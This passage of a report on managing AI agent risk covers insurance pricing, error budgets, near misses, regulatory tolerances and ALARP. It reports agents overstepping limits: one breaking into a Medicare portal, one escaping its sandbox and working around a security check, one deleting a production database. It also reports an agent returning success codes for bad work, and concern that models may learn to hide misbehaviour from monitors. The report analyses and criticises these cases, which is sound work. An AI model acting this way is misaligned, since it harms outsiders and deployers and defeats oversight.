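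All of those figures come from a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues gave each episode a hidden chance of failure and generated the agent's actions from it with some noise, so the traces were bound to contain a lot of information about the risk. Real traces appear to contain much less. On 5,000 real coding runs, their score separated bad runs from good ones with an AUC of 0.637, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the raw sequences of actions reached only 0.676.

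An insurer also has to quote a premium before the task begins, when the trace does not yet exist. Xu and colleagues address this by using completed traces from earlier work to set the rate. This is sensible, but the error in the rate would then depend on how closely the next run resembles the previous ones.

The evidence for the size of the losses is also thin. Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims, so they checked their dollar scale against 31 public cases, most of which did not involve an AI agent. The cases range from an $812 award over an Air Canada chatbot's mistake to a projected $2.3 billion from the cyberattack on Change Healthcare. An expert reviewed 300 of the labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss for only 53.7 per cent of the labels reviewed and partly endorsed the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results can be used to rank policies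 but not to set final insurance rates.

Even an accurate premium may be too small to keep the insurer in business. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, show this with the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposed set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users. A third party holds the agent's fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent needs the user's own money in advance, for example to exchange currency, its provider may also have to post collateral, and the user can buy cover for the rest:

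Premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount − collateral) × (1 + mark-up)

In one example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider posts $1 as collateral and the user pays a premium of 20 cents. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can cancel the job or go ahead without cover.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with invented inputs, including an average failure rate of 15 per cent. With no mark-up, users' average loss fell by 61 per cent compared with a market without insurance. With a 100 per cent mark-up, it fell by only 24 per cent, because the share of users buying cover dropped from 44.6 to 12.6 per cent. The collateral also prevented some failures, because providers of riskier agents had to post more of it and often declined the job.

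The insurer with no mark-up became insolvent, even though it knew every job's risk exactly. A premium equal to the expected payout only breaks even on average, so a run of bad luck leaves the insurer short. The simulation used a single random seed, so the size of the shortfall means little. A 10 per cent mark-up was enough to keep the insurer solvent in the simulation. Users' losses fell the most, by as much as 91 per cent, when the insurer badly underestimated the risk and charged too little to stay solvent. Three of the seven authors work for t54.ai, which hosts the standard's code, or Virtuals, whose payment system holds fees in a similar way.

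Xu and colleagues tested a premium of this type on their own synthetic portfolio and found it far too low. They counted how often a period's premiums covered its claims and administrative costs without outside capital or reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

| Weight on tail loss (λ) | Premium in the style of Hua and colleagues | Premium that includes CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sufficient in 1.7% of simulations | Sufficient in 23.8% |
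| 1.0 | Sufficient in 4.5% | Sufficient in 79.8% |

The CVaR charge helps a great deal, but an insurer whose premiums fall short in one period out of five still needs a lot of capital. The charge also makes insurance expensive. At a λ of 0.3, the hypothetical deployer with an expected loss of $120,000 a year and a CVaR of $1.26 million would pay about $504,000 for full cover, three-quarters of it for the tail. Insurance normally costs less than this because customers have their bad years at different times. The formula adds up each customer's own CVaR, which amounts to assuming that all the bad years coincide. Whether that is too cautious depends on how often a single fault hits many customers at once.

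### What insurers sell today

Most insurers do not yet price the risk from agents. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" cover, under policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it. In September, *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cited an industry report with a similar finding. Silent cover gives deployers no reason to prevent losses, because their premiums are the same however they use agents. It also leaves them unsure whether they are covered until they make a claim, and *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that disputes might already be forming.

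Insurers can end the ambiguity by excluding AI losses or by stating what they cover. Trout and colleagues say that many have begun to exclude them. But in August 2026, Reuters interviewed executives and analysts for a story published in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), and found that insurers were mostly clarifying existing cover rather than removing it. Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their wording. Both accounts could be right, because Reuters asked about cyber insurance, while Trout and colleagues also looked at general and professional liability.

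QBE told Reuters that a conventional cyber incident remains covered when AI is involved, and that it treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Trout and colleagues, four of whom work at QBE, argue that agents are more than another cyber risk, partly because an attacker can manipulate them with ordinary language. They note that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The disagreement affects what a deployer can recover, because existing policies need little change if agents only make familiar incidents more likely, but would not cover some losses if agents cause new kinds of loss.

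The head of Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, told Reuters that the hardest claims involve no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials. The PocketOS case is close to this. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Others are discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many customers at once.

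Beazley went further in September by adding a clause to its cyber policy to clarify how it treats AI-related attacks (Insurance Age, *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement*, 2026). The clause should help a company whose attackers use AI, but it is less clear that it would help one whose own agent deletes its data. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell narrower cover for problems such as fabricated output and models that underperform. A deployer should therefore describe its worst case to its insurer in writing and ask whether the policy would pay.

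### Whether the agent stays in its role

Xu and colleagues think insurers can price agents only in defined roles, with a fixed type of task, bounded permissions and a history of comparable runs. Their proposal excludes agents that explore freely, improve themselves or set new goals while working.

Their mathematical argument compares what an insurer gains by studying traces with the error from learning from a limited number of them. That error grows with the number of features the insurer has to track and shrinks as runs accumulate. A defined role limits the features, so a finite number of runs is enough for the gain to exceed the error. The insurer needs roughly twice as many runs if there are twice as many features, and four times as many if the information is half as valuable.

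Xu and colleagues conclude more than their theorem supports. It guarantees that pricing by trace will work for a narrow role with enough data, but the lack of a guarantee for a general-purpose agent does not prove that pricing would fail. The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and a model update could break that assumption even in a narrow role. Xu and colleagues accept that predicting a general agent's losses may be possible in principle. They make a better, practical argument that an insurer has to specify what a policy covers and a claims adjuster has to be able to tell whether a loss is covered.

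The PocketOS agent was assigned a narrow role, and an insurer that based its premium on that role would have charged very little. But the agent could access a key with authority over the whole account, and the loss came from an action outside its role. A policy limited to the role would have left PocketOS to pay for the loss, while one that covered all of the agent's actions would have made the insurer pay for a risk it had not priced.

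An insurer could avoid this by basing the price on the agent's permissions and checking that they match its role. It would need the same inventory of access that a deployer needs for scenario analysis, and it would have to repeat the check whenever the permissions changed. A refund agent with a fixed limit on its total payments would pass easily, but the losses in its worst month might also be small enough for the deployer to cover from income. Insurance is worth most to a company like PocketOS, whose agent could reach something the company could not do without, but insurers also have the least loss history for pricing such cases.

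## The view that a failure allowance should be set and revised in operation

A deployer with no loss history can still decide how many failures it will accept, count them as they happen, and restrict its agents when the count exceeds that limit. Supporters of this view take their method from Google, whose engineers use an error budget to decide how often an online service may fail.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's book on site reliability engineering (the job of keeping large online services running), sets out the procedure. Product managers choose a target, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests successfully over a quarter. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, which allows 1,000 failed requests in every million or, counted in time, about 43 minutes of complete outage in 30 days. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. When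 it runs out, releases stop and the team works on testing and repairs.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) stops all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs if a service has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. The policy halts changes because they cause roughly 70 per cent of outages. The threat of a halt also gives developers a reason to test more carefully as the budget runs low, if somebody has the authority to stop a release. Many companies may never use that authority. The forum post *Error Budgets Sound Great in Theory* (tianpan.co) reports a "massive gap" between Google's account and the practice at every other company its author had seen.

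### Why perfect reliability is the wrong target

Google argues that a service can be too reliable. Each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last, and the engineers who work on it are not building anything new. Users may not notice the difference, because someone whose phone works 99 per cent of the time cannot tell whether a website works 99.99 or 99.999 per cent of the time. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising its success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would bring in another $900, so the work is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

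The argument about cost applies to agents too. The hypothetical deployer from the earlier sections would have to spend $960,000 on human review to avoid $120,000 of expected losses. The argument about users is weaker for agents, because it depends on failures being small and roughly equal. An allowance that counted loss events would treat an ordinary year, in which 24 events cost the deployer $60,000, the same as its worst year, in which 24 events cost it $3 million.

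Google recognises the problem in its own services. If a contacts application sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers repair it while it runs, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it appropriate to take the whole service down.

### Adapting the allowance to agents

Engineers who apply error budgets to agents therefore tend to set a separate allowance for each severity level. *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, proposes four levels. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

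| Tier | Type of failure | Allowance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Irreversible or external action without proper authorisation | "Effectively zero" | An agent deletes a production database |
| SEV-2 | Wrong action that someone can reverse | Tight | An agent closes the wrong customer's account |
| SEV-3 | Failed task, with a safe stop and a clear notice to the user | Larger | An agent abandons a data migration and reports it |
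| SEV-4 | Inefficiency | Larger | An agent runs the same search ten times |

Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for agents than for websites. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, another practitioner's post, describes an agent that was available 99.4 per cent of the time while one customer's reports had been useless for three weeks. The team had switched to a cheaper model, and the agent kept returning success codes for bad work. The post recommends separate targets for whether the agent responds (99.5 per cent), whether its output has the right format (99.9 per cent) and whether it did what the user wanted (rarely below 95 per cent). The last target is the most important and takes the most work to measure, because a person or an automated grader has to check a sample of the output.

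The response to an overspent allowance also has to change. Halting releases makes sense for a website because most outages follow a change. An agent can delete a database when nobody has changed anything, and a release freeze would leave it running with the same permissions. *Agent Risk Management* (2026), an essay that draws on financial regulation, recommends reducing what the agent can do, for example by removing its write access or requiring human approval. The essay describes this as a move "from certification to convergence". Since nobody can foresee everything an agent will do, approval before deployment should begin a period of controlled exposure, in which the deployer keeps correcting the limits.

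*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes Microsoft software that automatically restricts an agent when more than 1 per cent of its actions violate policy, and lifts the restriction when the agent recovers. Each agent also has a trust score that determines its permissions. New agents start with read-only access in an isolated environment, and an agent's score declines if it does nothing to maintain it. The 1 per cent limit counts a forbidden look at a file and a forbidden deletion as one violation each, a weakness that severity tiers are meant to fix.

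Google uses error budgets differently with the agents that repair its services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a risk check before each action that considers current incidents, the time of day and how much of the service's error budget remains. An agent that normally handles minor incidents alone must get human approval when the risk is high, and engineers can withdraw that independence from every agent at once. The budget belongs to the service, so an outage that the agent did not cause could still limit what it can do without approval. That seems sensible, because customers have less patience for an agent's mistake after a recent outage, whatever caused the outage.

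A deployer would also want a warning that it is using its allowance too quickly, before the allowance is gone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (an SLO, or service level objective, is the reliability target) recommends calling an engineer when a service uses 2 per cent of its 30-day budget in an hour or 5 per cent in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10 per cent in three days. These alerts suit services with heavy traffic. The hypothetical deployer runs only about 28 tasks an hour, so an allowance of 0.1 per cent would permit 20 cases of misbehaviour a month. Each case would use 5 per cent of the allowance, which is enough to trigger a call to an engineer.

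For services with little traffic, Google suggests generating artificial requests, pooling related services and making each failure less harmful. A deployer could do the first by running its agents on test tasks, but Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones. Making failures less harmful, as Railway did by delaying deletions for 48 hours, is more promising.

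There is little evidence that any of this reduces harm. The practitioners' posts offer experience and advice, and mosiddi describes a design without results. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that one AI tool cut the average time to contain an incident by 10 per cent and another by about 44 per cent, but both tools help human engineers investigate, and the paper gives no rate of harmful actions by agents. None of these accounts compares agents' harmful errors before and after a deployer adopted an error budget.

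Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), the draft specification for the toolkit's error budgets, contains arithmetic errors that would make the budgets unusable. In one worked example, the allowance is 0.005, or half a per cent of tasks, but a single failure counts as 1.0 against it, so one failure would exhaust the allowance even after a million successes. In another, 5 per cent of tasks fail, ten times the permitted rate, but the formula gives about 26 million because it divides the allowance by the number of seconds in 30 days. A deployer that relied on these formulas would notice the mistakes almost immediately, which suggests that the method had been used little when Microsoft wrote the draft.

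### The weak signal from rare harms

An allowance works as a warning only if failures happen often enough to count, and the most severe failures are too rare for that. Suppose a deployer allows one severe loss event a year and its agents cause an average of three. If the events are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of a month without any is e^(−3/12), or 78 per cent. For agents that averaged the permitted one a year, the chance would be 92 per cent, so the deployer can learn very little from one clean month about whether its agents are within the allowance.

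| Period | Chance of no severe event at the permitted rate (one a year) | Chance at three times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 78% |
| 3 months | 78% | 47% |
| 6 months | 61% | 22% |
| 12 months | 37% | 5% |

Even a full year is less informative than the last row suggests, because one event is within the allowance and the deployer would act only on the second. Agents with the tripled rate would stay within the allowance in 20 per cent of years, and agents that averaged exactly one event a year would exceed it by chance in 26 per cent. To bring both figures below 5 per cent, the deployer would need more than five years of records from agents that did not change in that time.

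Google concedes that when a service handles only a few valuable requests, it may make sense to investigate every failure, but by then the alert has come "too late". Setting the allowance at zero does not help, because the first breach is itself the harm. Microsoft's draft treats a zero allowance as exhausted before the agent has done anything. This is logical, since a zero allowance amounts to a prohibition, which a deployer has to enforce through permissions because there is nothing to count.

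The figures above also assume that severe events are independent. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026* objects that agent failures come in spikes, because a model update or a change to the agent's instructions affects every later request of the same kind. If one bad update a year caused all three severe events together, the chance of a clean month would rise from 78 to 92 per cent. This is the same as for agents that kept to the limit, so the deployer would have no warning until all three events happened at once.

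The post recommends watching the rate of failure more closely than the total, and resetting the allowance for task success after any significant change to the agent. The second suggestion is risky because a deployer that bases the allowance on the new model's measured failure rate will give a worse model a larger allowance. The deployer should measure the failure rate again after each change, but still set the limit according to how much harm it can bear.

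Google releases changes gradually to limit the damage from sudden failures. A service with a target of 99.999 per cent would use up its monthly budget in 26 seconds of total failure, faster than many monitoring systems can react. If the faulty change reaches only 1 per cent of users, the same budget lasts 43 minutes. A deployer could give a new model to 1 per cent of its agents first. This would quickly expose a common fault and limit the damage from it, but would rarely expose a fault that causes three severe events a year across the whole fleet. A month's trial on 1 per cent of the agents would have only about a one in 400 chance of producing even one such event.

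### Near misses as an earlier signal

Supporters of failure allowances can reply that near misses provide evidence as well as severe events. A near miss is misbehaviour that could have caused a loss but did not, perhaps because a permission check blocked it. *Agent Risk Management* recommends monitoring near misses, policy breaches and cases where people overrule the agent. *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets* proposes turning every incident and near miss into a permanent test for later versions.

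Near misses could be a far better signal. Suppose agents with one severe event a year also have 18 near misses a month, and the two rates rise and fall in proportion. Agents with three severe events a year would then have 54 near misses a month. A deployer that investigated whenever the monthly count reached 32 would detect the tripled rate in the first month almost every time, and would have a false alarm less than once in 500 months.

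All of this depends on near misses and severe events having the same causes. If a new model attempts twice as many forbidden deletions and the permission system stops most of them, the number of blocked attempts will be a good warning. But a severe event may involve no blocked attempts, as was the case with the PocketOS deletion. The useful warning there would have been an earlier case of an agent searching unrelated files for credentials. A deployer would find such a case only if it recorded these searches and regarded them as misbehaviour.

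The deployer also has to count near misses the same way every month. A better monitor will find more of them, so the count may rise even if the agents have not become worse. If teams lose permissions whenever they report a near miss, they will report fewer. Thurgood's policy is explicitly not a punishment for missing the target, and an allowance for agents would need the same understanding. Automatic records of blocked actions help because nobody has to volunteer them.

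Finally, someone has to respond in time. Another Railway customer lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did, which was in effect a near miss for everyone else who used the API. A rule requiring a repair after one such report would have been more useful than any monthly count.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA, already requires banks, insurers and pension funds to record near misses and use them as evidence when they assess their risks and controls (*Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management*, 2026).

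### Tolerances for a single disruption

APRA also requires firms to set limits that do not depend on how often things go wrong. For each critical operation, such as payments or claims processing, a firm must decide the longest disruption it would tolerate, the most data it could accept losing, and the minimum service it would maintain during the disruption. The board approves these limits. The firm must test its plans against severe but plausible scenarios, hold an exercise every year, and notify APRA within 24 hours if a disruption exceeds its tolerance.

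Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has rules for banks and insurers similar to the FCA's. Firms set each tolerance at the point where further disruption would threaten their safety and soundness. They must assume that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability. This avoids the weak-signal problem, since a firm can test whether it would recover from a deleted database without knowing how often its agents delete one. If PocketOS had set a limit of one day's lost data and tried to restore its database after a simulated deletion, it would have discovered that the backups disappeared with the volume and that its newest remaining copy was three months old.

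These tolerances limit the effect of a single disruption but not how often disruptions happen. A firm with a 24-hour tolerance could have a 20-hour outage every month, or 240 hours a year, and stay within it each time. Those outages would far exceed the error budget for a service with a 99.9 per cent target, which Google's *Availability Table* puts at 8.76 hours of downtime a year. A deployer therefore has good reason to use both an error budget for frequent failures and tested tolerances for long interruptions.

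Neither regulator's limits mean that a firm should always keep a service running. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that continuing may do more harm than stopping when a firm cannot be sure that its data is correct. A deployer whose agent has been altering customer records would be in that position, and might do best to suspend the service even if that means exceeding its time limit.

Some of the worst things an agent can do cause no interruption. An agent that sends one client's medical records to another leaves every system running and every file intact. The firm would remain within all three of its tolerances, and restoring a backup would not make the records private again.

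## The view that some agent misbehaviour should not be budgeted for

Some critics reject budgeting for part of what agents do because money cannot make up for some harms. They would keep agents away from systems where such harms could happen, and would repair or withdraw an agent with certain faults even if it had caused only small losses so far. An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows why, although it cost very little.

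### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

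| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
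| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach a few days later, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

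On 10 November the Australian government promised "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including a suggested "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. The review recommended that officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents but did not set any, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). None of these measures is law yet, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

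Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and its direct implications "minor". Both can be true, but only the direct implications would affect a budget for losses.

### Risks that outsiders did not accept

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer here, and the breach would have barely shown up in its loss records. Services Australia investigated the breach and secured the portal, and its analysts worked through at least one night. The agency had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's research and did not know it had been until September.

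Other outsiders have had similar experiences. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not undo the change. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters published the story.

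Someone asked to accept a risk can ask what they will gain, demand protection or refuse. An outsider has none of these choices. The deployer decides how much risk to impose and keeps the benefit. Paying compensation later does not fix this, because the deployer still set the terms alone. The outsider may also never find out who caused the harm, and so never file a claim. A reserve could therefore cover every valid claim filed and still leave many victims uncompensated.

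A strict requirement for consent would forbid too much. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and few people think that driving should stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable rule, under which exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians benefit from road transport, and licensing, speed limits and compulsory insurance protect them. The Medicare case seems to have had no comparable benefit or protection. Services Australia gained nothing from the agent's research, and no rule guaranteed that it would hear about the breach.

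This argument is most persuasive as a limit on where agents may act. If a deployer confines an agent to the deployer's own systems, the agent can still harm customers, but they have a contract and can leave. An agent with open access to the internet can harm anyone, and the deployer cannot get their consent first.

### Repairs that a budget makes easy to postpone

A budget can also lead a deployer to accept a repairable fault as an ordinary cost. Suppose a fault in an agent costs its deployer $10,000 a year and the deployer's customers another $50,000, and a repair would cost $30,000. A manager with an annual budget will find it $20,000 cheaper to leave the fault alone this year, and will reach the same conclusion next year. After five years the deployer will have lost $50,000 and its customers $250,000. The manager acted in good faith and calculated correctly, but looked only one year ahead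 and counted only the deployer's losses.

Governments have responded to this problem with fines. In 2022, after criminals stole customer data from several large Australian companies, the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, said it was not enough for companies to see a penalty as "the cost of doing business", Dawn reported. Parliament then raised the maximum penalty for serious or repeated privacy breaches from A$2.22 million to at least A$50 million. A higher penalty gives companies more reason to make repairs, but one that expects to pay rarely can still treat it as a business cost.

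The danger depends on the type of budget. Google's error budget policy requires the responsible team to make repairs after a large enough incident. A bank-style reserve has no such rule, so a deployer can pay for a loss and leave the fault unrepaired. An insurer might at least refuse to cover a fault that the deployer already knew about. A deployer could reduce the problem by counting its customers' losses and requiring a repair after the second loss with the same cause. That would not help with faults that only the model's developer can repair, and a deployer that cannot get a repair has to decide whether to keep using the model.

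### Small failures as symptoms of wrong aims

The third argument is that an agent's small failures may share a cause in the model's goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, made this case in July 2026 in response to an unusually frank report from OpenAI. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In limited internal use, it also did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted.

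In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the task's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, it worked around the check and told its user it was doing so.

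OpenAI suspended access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to keep better track of its instructions, added a monitor that could pause a session, and gave users a clearer view of long sessions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored access.

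Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for suspending the model and publishing the report, but thinks it did not fix the main problem. In his view, the model put finishing the task ahead of its instructions rather than simply forgetting them, and it would do so again whenever it found a way. Each patch closes one route and a more capable successor will find others, so developers who keep patching individual failures are, he writes, "sitting on a time bomb". He also worries that developers will see fewer warnings in future, because these models mostly revealed their escapes by reporting that they had finished the job, and further training might teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

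If he is right, a failure allowance could be badly misleading. Suppose an agent tries to get around its restrictions in 100 tasks a month and oversight stops 80 of the attempts. If a better monitor stops 95, the failures that get through fall from 20 to 5. The deployer appears to have solved most of the problem, but the agent is trying as often as before. To find out whether the agent's aims have changed, the deployer would have to count attempts, including in kinds of work that the patches did not cover. Fewer attempts there would be encouraging, although a model that had learned to hide them would produce the same result.

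Engineers have made a similar mistake with hardware. NASA first found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets in 1981. The shuttle kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and destroyed the Challenger, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, argued that the earlier flights were weak evidence of safety, because the seals were not designed to sustain any damage.

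The comparison is limited because NASA's engineers knew how the seals were supposed to work, whereas Mowshowitz is inferring a model's aims from a few episodes. OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and it may have learned to persist too much without having aims that would be dangerous in other settings. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored access. But the Medicare breach had already happened when OpenAI published its report, and it followed the same pattern, in which an agent that failed to get data from one place broke into another. The earliest known record of the breach at OpenAI dates from August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, so a developer can easily underestimate how many such failures it has had.

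Mowshowitz thinks a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions should lose its access permanently, much as an employer would dismiss a person who did the same. He recognises that abandoning a whole training run over such behaviour would seem unreasonable today. A deployer can more easily switch to another model or give the agent less access, and it should do so after repeated deliberate circumvention, even if its losses are well within budget.

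### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety law has a long-established way of deciding which risks people may leave in place. British employers must reduce risks to health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call making risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board, concerned a miner killed by a rockfall. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In court, the employer must show that it could not reasonably have done more.

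ALARP applies only below an upper limit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out three regions of risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Region | Guideline for a person's annual risk of death | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, save in exceptional circumstances |
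| Tolerable | Between the upper and lower limits | Reduce the risk until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Maintain the usual precautions |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public because others impose the risk on them, which gives some support to the argument from consent.

The ALARP test demands more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits:

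adopt the precaution if cost ≤ k × harm avoided

In an ordinary comparison, k is 1. The HSE has no fixed value for gross disproportion, but it has suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. Reviewing every task would cost the hypothetical deployer from earlier sections eight times the losses avoided, so the deployer would have to review every task if k were 10.

The result changes if the deployer first reviews the tasks that touch production data, which even the ordinary test requires. Reviewing the remaining 235,200 tasks would cost $940,800 and avoid $60,000 in losses, a ratio of almost 16, so the deployer could leave those tasks unreviewed even with k at 10. These figures cover only the deployer's own losses, and adding harm to outsiders could change the result again. The legal duty concerns health and safety, so applying it to lost money or data is an analogy.

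No regulator has set an equivalent upper limit for agents, such as the highest acceptable chance that an agent will expose a person's medical records. A hospital that chose its own limit would need to consider the total number of exposures it allows as well as the risk to each patient. Even a limit of one in 100,000 per patient per year allows an average of two exposures a year among 200,000 patients. Stating a limit is still useful because it gives the hospital a reason to refuse an agent that exceeds it, however much money the agent would save.

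### What current rules say about accepting residual risk

The European Union's AI Act has a test that resembles ALARP. Article 9 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires measures that reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, is "judged to be acceptable". Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible" and control those they cannot eliminate. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, so they have to state a number.

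Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only those that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A coding agent that deletes a car rental company's bookings would probably fall outside it. Article 9 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal paper on proportionality in the Act, concludes that further guidance is needed.

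Article 9 does not apply yet either. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first date was originally 2 August 2026. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, legislators postponed it mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

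The Act bans some uses of AI outright. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But even this ban does not require a zero chance of failure. According to Cooley, if a system was not built for that purpose, the ban on selling it applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

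Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, gives organisations guidance on agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a company's summary of the June 2026 version, lists what an organisation should weigh against the benefits before it deploys an agent, including whether the agent's actions are reversible and what data it can access. The organisation should then "formally accept residual risk". The summary adds that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent does. Formal acceptance identifies who made the decision, but that person accepts the risk on behalf of others who may never hear of it.

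In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Under the framework, a system should be halted if, for example, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. It also recommends documenting residual risk so that users know about possible harm. That helps people who choose to use a system, but not outsiders such as Services Australia.

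### What a refusal leaves unanswered

The best reply to all three arguments is that refusing to estimate a risk does not remove it. PocketOS's written rules did not stop its agent from deleting the database. A deployer who lets an agent keep the access that makes a harm possible has accepted some chance of that harm. An estimate would at least show how large the chance is and whether the promised safeguards have reduced it.

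Withdrawing the agent carries risk too, because someone else has to do the work. In 2024, human error caused roughly three in ten of the data breaches that organisations reported to Australia's privacy regulator. Suppose a clinic sends 500,000 letters a year. Its staff put the wrong patient's details in one letter in 20,000, and an agent would do so in one in 50,000. If the clinic rejects the agent because it would expose some records, 25 patients a year suffer a breach instead of 10. The clinic needs estimates of both error rates to make this comparison. It would also need to check that the agent could not send thousands of wrong letters in one faulty batch.

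Security officials already ask organisations to accept more of one risk to reduce another. ASD's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to "increase risk appetite" for brief outages, because fixing security flaws faster will sometimes take a service offline. A board that refused to accept any outage would leave its systems open to attack for longer.

The comparison with human work does not justify every use of an agent. A human researcher studying medical spending would almost certainly have stopped at the public data, so the Medicare agent added a new risk to the work. OpenAI gained a piece of research, while a public agency bore the risk. In such a case the deployer should remove the agent's access or not run it, even if the expected loss is low.

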